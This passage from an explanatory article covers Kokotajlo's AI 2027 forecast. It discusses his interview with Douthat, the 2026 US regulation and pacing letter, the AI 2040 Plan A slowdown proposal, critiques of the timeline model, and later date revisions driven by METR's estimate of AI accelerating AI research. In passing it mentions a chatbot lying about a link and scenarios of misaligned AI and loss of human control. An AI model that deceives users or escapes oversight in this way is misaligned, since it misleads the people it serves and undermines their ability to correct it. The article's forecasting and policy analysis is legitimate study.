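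Kokotajlo's evidence was a set of emails that became public in court cases involving OpenAI. They show its founders arguing over who would control the company, which they said they had started to prevent an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. In one email that he and his colleagues quote, Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk and Sam Altman against a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". The emails are good evidence that the founders took the danger seriously and didn't fully trust one another, but they don't show that any of them wanted to be a dictator.

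Kokotajlo also said that AI leaders "definitely" expect AI to supersede the human race. He mostly meant that superintelligences would run everything while people sat back and drank margaritas. He thought this expectation was extremely common, but that Altman's 2017 idea of humans merging with AI was not. Douthat suspected that some people in AI hold a darker view, that it is "speciesist" to care too much whether humanity survives. Kokotajlo agreed that such people exist, but neither man said how many there are or whether any run a company. Kokotajlo's impression of what AI leaders expect is some evidence, since he had worked at OpenAI, but he offered no documents to support it.

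### Regulation before a disaster

Douthat said governments are very bad at regulating against problems they haven't experienced. He wondered whether people who want limits on AI should be rooting for an accident in which an AI running some safety system makes a mistake that kills many people. Kokotajlo wouldn't hope for that, but he agreed that humanity regulates much better after harsh experience. Misalignment scares him for this reason, because once the disaster has happened it is too late to regulate. Smaller failures, such as a chatbot lying about a link, help scientists, but he didn't expect them to make governments act.

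The events of 2026 don't fit this pessimism very well, because the US government acted without waiting for the kind of disaster Douthat described. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice. But officials can't learn a model's goals just by having access to it before release, and Kokotajlo's scenario goes wrong inside the company, before the public has the most capable models.

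The Hugging Face break-in in July was a harsh experience on a small scale, and it influenced the AI companies. On 28 July more than a thousand of their employees published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Choussat and Khoja (2026) report in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the letter asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes the letter's statement that society "may need the option to buy time". The letter therefore asked for the ability to slow down, a smaller request than an immediate slowdown.

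The signatories said that competition stops any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that does so alone falls behind. Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House and that OpenAI had helped word the letter. Kokotajlo's warning against taking such statements at face value still applies, but asking for rules that would bind one's own company is at least some evidence of concern.

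By 4 December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals, none of which had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in Transformer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing Kokotajlo's worry, because it would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, only months later.

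### AI 2040: Plan A

Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises Plan A, which Kokotajlo's team released in July 2026, as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the plan's scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that the team had arranged the options by speed. Plan D is to race as fast as possible. Under Plan C, the United States slows down by a few months but keeps a lead over China. Under Plan B, it also forces China to slow down, by means ranging from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes. Plan S shuts everything down. Plan A lets research continue, more slowly and in the open, under a deal with China.

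The deal depends on what Kokotajlo calls total research transparency. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, but slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training new models. Other data centres would do the training and publish everything, with inspectors from several countries on site. Choussat and Khoja describe the usual objection to a slowdown, that the United States couldn't make sure China was slowing down too. The team answers that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect.

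The same openness is meant to deal with the "armies" of AIs. Kokotajlo asked Lawfare how the Supreme Court could judge whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally if it didn't know what the AIs were doing. Publishing methods would also help companies elsewhere catch up, and he wants the leading companies spread over several countries because a government could nationalise all the ones within its borders. But dangerous methods would also reach more people. Kokotajlo lists terrorists with bioweapons as a problem, but ranks them last, well below loss of control and concentration of power.

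Another difficulty is that computing power would keep growing during the delay. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes research about three times as fast, so a hundred times makes it about ten times as fast. If the deal collapsed after a hundredfold increase, a year's progress towards superintelligence would by that estimate take about five weeks. The plan's remedy is to destroy the data centres built since the deal began, but this would have to work when the two countries had stopped cooperating.

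Even with the plan, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and he doesn't expect anyone to solve the alignment problem in time. He may also regret that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first and would make a deal more likely, so the bills in Congress matter more to his plan than the original scenario suggests.

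### Consciousness and human purpose

Douthat had noticed that AI researchers say consciousness doesn't matter and then talk as if AIs were conscious. Kokotajlo, who trained as a philosopher, was sure that superintelligences would act as if they were conscious. He thought most philosophers would say they probably had real experiences too, though this is controversial. Douthat suspected that an AI would have to step back from its own thinking to correct its mistakes or form a view of its "cosmic destiny". Kokotajlo replied that if consciousness is this kind of reflection, AIs will probably have it, because nobody can be really good at difficult tasks without reflecting on how they might be wrong. The forecast doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious, and Kokotajlo and colleagues invite readers who doubt that AIs understand anything to read "understands" as "behaves as if it understands".

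Douthat's last question was what people would be for if AI did all the work, and what Kokotajlo would tell his children. Kokotajlo was much less confident here. He said he would try to teach them wisdom and virtue, which are good in themselves and not just useful for getting jobs, and he imagined adult life as a series of things people did for fun, a bit like video games. Douthat has a religious answer, which he saved for another conversation, but he also hoped people would explore space, as in *Star Trek*. Kokotajlo loved the idea of expanding into space, but thought the AIs would do the designing and planning, and that people would only mess things up if they tried to do it themselves.

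## How listeners and critics responded, and how the dates moved

Few people published anything about the episode. Douthat wrote about it in a newsletter, a book club at the University of Maryland posted the transcript, and Vice President JD Vance discussed Kokotajlo on the next episode. Nearly all of the public argument was about AI 2027, and its critics mostly ignored the interview.

### Douthat's newsletter and Vance's answer

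The day after the episode came out, Douthat (2025) wrote in *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* that he wasn't moving his family to a bunker in Alaska, but he gave three reasons to take the forecast seriously. First, AI had improved faster than many observers expected, and bold predictions, including Kokotajlo's from 2021, had tended to do better than cautious ones. Second, even slower change would leave people feeling obsolete and risk a great disaster. Third, many of the people running AI companies believe in these radical futures, which matters even if they are deluded.

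The point about slower change seems the strongest because it doesn't depend on any date. It also fits Douthat's argument in the interview, where he was more sceptical about how fast change would come than about where it would lead.

In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, released on 21 May 2025, Douthat asked Vance about AI and jobs and mentioned that his last guest had prophesied doom. Vance expected AI to change jobs more than destroy them. As an example, he said that people in the 1970s predicted cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, but that there are more tellers now, doing slightly different work. He was more worried about teenagers growing attached to chatbots and about AI making bank accounts insecure.

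The cash machine took over one part of a teller's job and left the rest to people. Kokotajlo had argued that AGI could also do whatever work people moved on to, so the example doesn't really address his point. When Douthat pointed out that Vance was predicting a relatively slow pace of change, Vance agreed.

Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper but hadn't listened to the podcast. Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He thought the church was better equipped than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI, and hoped Pope Leo would do so.

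### Was it an investor pitch?

In August 2025 the writer SE Gyges argued that AI 2027 worked as a pitch to OpenAI's investors. OpenAI had lost about $5 billion in 2024 and was trying to raise $40 billion. Gyges estimated that it would run out of money by 2030 unless it raised more or changed course. In the scenario, OpenBrain, which Gyges took to be a thinly disguised OpenAI, has $191 billion in annual revenue, a value of $8 trillion and no serious competitor by October 2027. Gyges didn't think Kokotajlo was promoting OpenAI on purpose, but thought he had absorbed the company's view of the future and couldn't imagine a different one.

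One commenter replied that the scenario's authors had said they hoped it wouldn't happen, that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety, and that the story would work just as well with another company in the lead. Gyges conceded one misreading. In the scenario, OpenBrain's research goes 50% faster than it would without AI, but Gyges had taken this to mean 50% faster than its competitors' research.

A forecast can suit a company's investors and still be right, so the charge is mainly a reason to check the numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked OpenAI's finances in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted, so they hadn't exaggerated it. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, whereas the scenario had companies worth that much in June. But Gyges doubted that OpenAI could ever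 cover its costs, and revenue alone doesn't show whether it can.

Gyges also complained that readers took AI 2027 as a warning about China instead of unsafe AI. In the story, the Chinese AI is always misaligned and only the American one might be safe, so making AI safe and beating China look like the same task. Gyges thought Vance's answer about a pause showed that the scenario had failed with the official who mattered most. Another commenter read the same answer as a great success, because Vance treated a pause as conceivable even though Washington had been preoccupied with China for over a decade.

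Vance's answer is too ambiguous to decide between them, especially since Douthat had mentioned the arms race in his question. Gyges has a better case about the story, because Kokotajlo mainly uses rivalry with China to explain why governments keep going, and a reader could easily conclude that the governments are right to do so.

### What was wrong with the curve

The most damaging criticism came from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. In June 2025 titotal published a very long critique of the timeline model, the calculation behind the forecast's dates for a superhuman coder.

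The accelerating version of the model, in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last, has a strange property. If the doublings continue forever, the total time is still finite:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, AI can handle tasks of infinite length by December 2028, however little it could do in March 2025. If it had started with tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a starting point 60 billion times lower, it would need about 46 doublings instead of ten to reach the 250-hour tasks in Jurkovic's forecast. But it would get there only 16 months later, after about 45 months instead of 29. When a Reddit user tried this starting point in the full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

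An equation can be a fair approximation for a few years and break down later, so reaching infinity doesn't by itself rule out the curve. But titotal thought the forecasters had given little reason to choose this curve, and showed how much the choice matters. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the historical data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other only a few months.

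titotal also found errors in how the authors had built and presented the model. Run backwards, it implied that AI research was going about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was 3–30%. The authors had fitted a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. And a graph that the team had shared widely didn't come from the model at all.

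In its full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team accepted several of these points. A bug had caused most of the trouble with running the model backwards, and fixing it moved the median for a superhuman coder nine months later. The team then made all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, along with a few of its own. In the simpler version of the model, with Lifland's estimates, the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid both critics $500.

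The team still thought growth could accelerate, and now thought this possibility deserved more weight than the original 45%. They measure tasks in human working time, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. An AI can reach that point with finite resources only if its time horizon at some stage grows faster than exponentially. That seems right, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or whether 10% is the right figure, and the forecast depends heavily on both.

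titotal also thought people shouldn't base life decisions on a model like this. The team answered that they can't avoid relying on some guess. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on how long legal careers will last, and an explicit model, even a flawed one, is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on LessWrong, similarly praised the technical work but found titotal too confident about the philosophical conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thanked titotal for a detailed and fair engagement with the model.

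The critique seriously undermines the timeline model, but it undermines the scenario less because the scenario wasn't derived from the model. One member of the team guessed that the model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. But many readers assumed that the scenario depended on the model, and the graphs made it easy to think so.

### Grading the first year

By February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with events. They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

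AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and its takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, spans 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these figures become 32 months (21 / 0.65) and 51 months (33 / 0.65), which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026 the authors revised the pace to about 75%, at which the takeoff would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

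This assumes the pace stays constant. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, and their newer model, which accounted for that slower growth, put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% figure is also less reliable than it looks. AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. On METR's measure of task length, progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario, but only 66% of the pace on the faulty graph that titotal had criticised. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given an overall figure of 75%. The authors also graded their own predictions, although they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet for others to check.

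### One forecast, several milestones

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates later and then earlier. The team also changed its forecast milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would rather rely on than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The researcher is harder to achieve because research also requires deciding what to try.

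| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The scenario as a whole | "more like 2028" |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Median November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

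Treating these forecasts as one leads to errors. *The Prophecy Industrial Complex*, a newsletter article, reported that AI 2027 had "quietly nudged" its median for AGI from 2027 to about 2030, and dated the launch to early 2024. The launch was in April 2025, and 2027 was the authors' mode, not their median. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about this distinction to the top of the scenario. Comparing "more like 2028" with "late 2029" also understates how much later Kokotajlo's dates had become, because the first date is for the whole scenario and the second is for its first milestone.

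In April 2026 AI Futures Project said its dates were moving earlier again because coding agents had improved faster than the team expected. Kokotajlo now thought the length of tasks the agents could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of 5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough that he lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. At 4 months per doubling, that change moves the forecast about six months earlier. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

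In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said their timelines had shortened only slightly, though Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was about half a year earlier than in April. Lifland's median was January 2030, and Halstead's was January 2029. They also raised their estimate of the pace of progress to 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027.

They also had a new method, which avoids much of the argument about infinite task lengths. It starts from how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making coders twice as fast, that the amount by which this speedup exceeded 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The inputs are still guesses,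 based partly on surveys of Anthropic employees, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

### The METR estimate and the November update

The largest change came less than three months later, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

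Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of a doubling is about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8). They put this five months ahead of AI 2027. The 1.7 estimate is hard to reconcile with the team's 17% figure, which Newman had reported earlier in the year, so either the boost had grown very quickly or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

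In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They examined the model's settings and structure to find out what was wrong, but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

All the forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If the recent trend continued without accelerating further, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from how much staff said AI helped them gave a date of mid-2028. The team called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, along the lines of *Plan A*.

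They also kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate, and the median date in those runs was February 2027, three months away. That result deserves little weight, because the model had given METR's estimate less than a 4% chance. Its structure may be wrong, and selecting its most extreme runs doesn't fix that. The straight-line extrapolation is cruder but easier to trust.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, also found METR's evidence alarming in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company had said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

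Mowshowitz (2026) was more cautious about the dates in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He pointed out that when growth is exponential, a small error in how fast it accelerates can move the date a lot. METR's own range allows for a smaller effect from AI. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast and AI caused 80% of that increase, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, well below 1.7.

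Earlier in 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd had doubted that AI was the cause, though he thought it was too early to tell. He argued that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. METR's investigation is the best answer so far to this objection, but the 80% is a guess about causes, which are much harder to establish than the acceleration itself.

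A one-off improvement is also possible. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But METR's comparison period already includes about a year of reasoning models, so their arrival can't easily explain a further doubling since October 2025.

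Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration of AI R&D. This counts against Newman's bottleneck objection for now, though a bottleneck might only appear once AI does much more of the work. Anthropic redacted parts of the public report, so outsiders can't fully check the finding.
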